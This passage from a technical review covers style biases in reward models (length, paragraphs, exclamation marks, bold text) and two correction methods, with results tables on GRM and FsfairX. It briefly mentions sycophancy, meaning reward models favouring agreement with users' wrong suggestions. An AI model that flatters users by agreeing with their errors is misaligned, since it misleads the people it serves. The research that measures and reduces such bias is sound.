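That explanation is reasonable but untested, because the older and newer models differ in many other ways. Testing it properly would require training the same reward model with and without the selected data. The reversal may also be specific to mathematics. On RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, the larger Llama-based Skywork model's scores still correlated positively with length (0.267). The same reward model can evidently favour longer answers on one dataset and penalise them on another, so a correction that suits one dataset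 may be wrong for the other.

Removing a single direction did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. Removing the directions for length, answer position and expressed uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, the same as removing the length direction alone.

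### Correcting five style biases at once

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, targeted five features together: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's words, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they found the neurons in the reward model whose activations correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively. When scoring an answer, they replaced those activations with their median values, so that the neurons no longer carried information about that answer's style. The method changes fewer than 2% of the neurons and requires no retraining.

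They tested it on two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, using pairs in which the better answer had less of a given feature. The table shows accuracy on these pairs, with a simple length penalty for comparison.

| Reward model and correction | Better answer is shorter | Fewer paragraphs | Fewer exclamation marks | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.3 | 90.7 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 91.0 | 92.6 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
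| GRM, neuron method | 89.4 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 89.1 |
| FsfairX | 77.9 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 86.7 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 85.1 | 86.6 | 77.3 | 89.7 |
| FsfairX, neuron method | 78.0 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 86.8 |

The neuron method raised accuracy by only about 0.1 points when the better answer was shorter, whereas the length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy by seven points. Unlike the penalty, the neuron method did not lower either model's accuracy when the better answer was longer, but such a small correction could do little harm.

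The length penalty also improved accuracy on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs or exclamation marks, which is the opposite of substitution. The earlier example suggests that this happens because long answers tend to have more paragraphs, so penalising length also penalises paragraphs. Confidence may behave differently because hedging adds words, so a length penalty favours confident answers. Whether correcting one bias reduces or worsens another may therefore depend on how the two features vary together. However, these results come from fixed pairs of answers, and training could change the relationship.

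Shinoda and colleagues then trained language models using preferences from the corrected reward models. With the neuron method, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points across all four combinations of reward model and language model. The simple length penalty raised this rate more but lowered the unadjusted win rate in all four combinations, while the neuron method raised the unadjusted rate in three. The neuron method barely changed the length of the trained models' answers, so removing length bias probably explains little of its benefit.

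The neuron method made both reward models slightly worse on one of the biases it targets. Accuracy fell by about one point on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. Shinoda and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that interventions for different biases may affect one another, a question they leave for future work. Applying the paragraph correction alone to the same pairs would help to test this explanation. If it is right, accuracy should fall only when the other corrections are also active.
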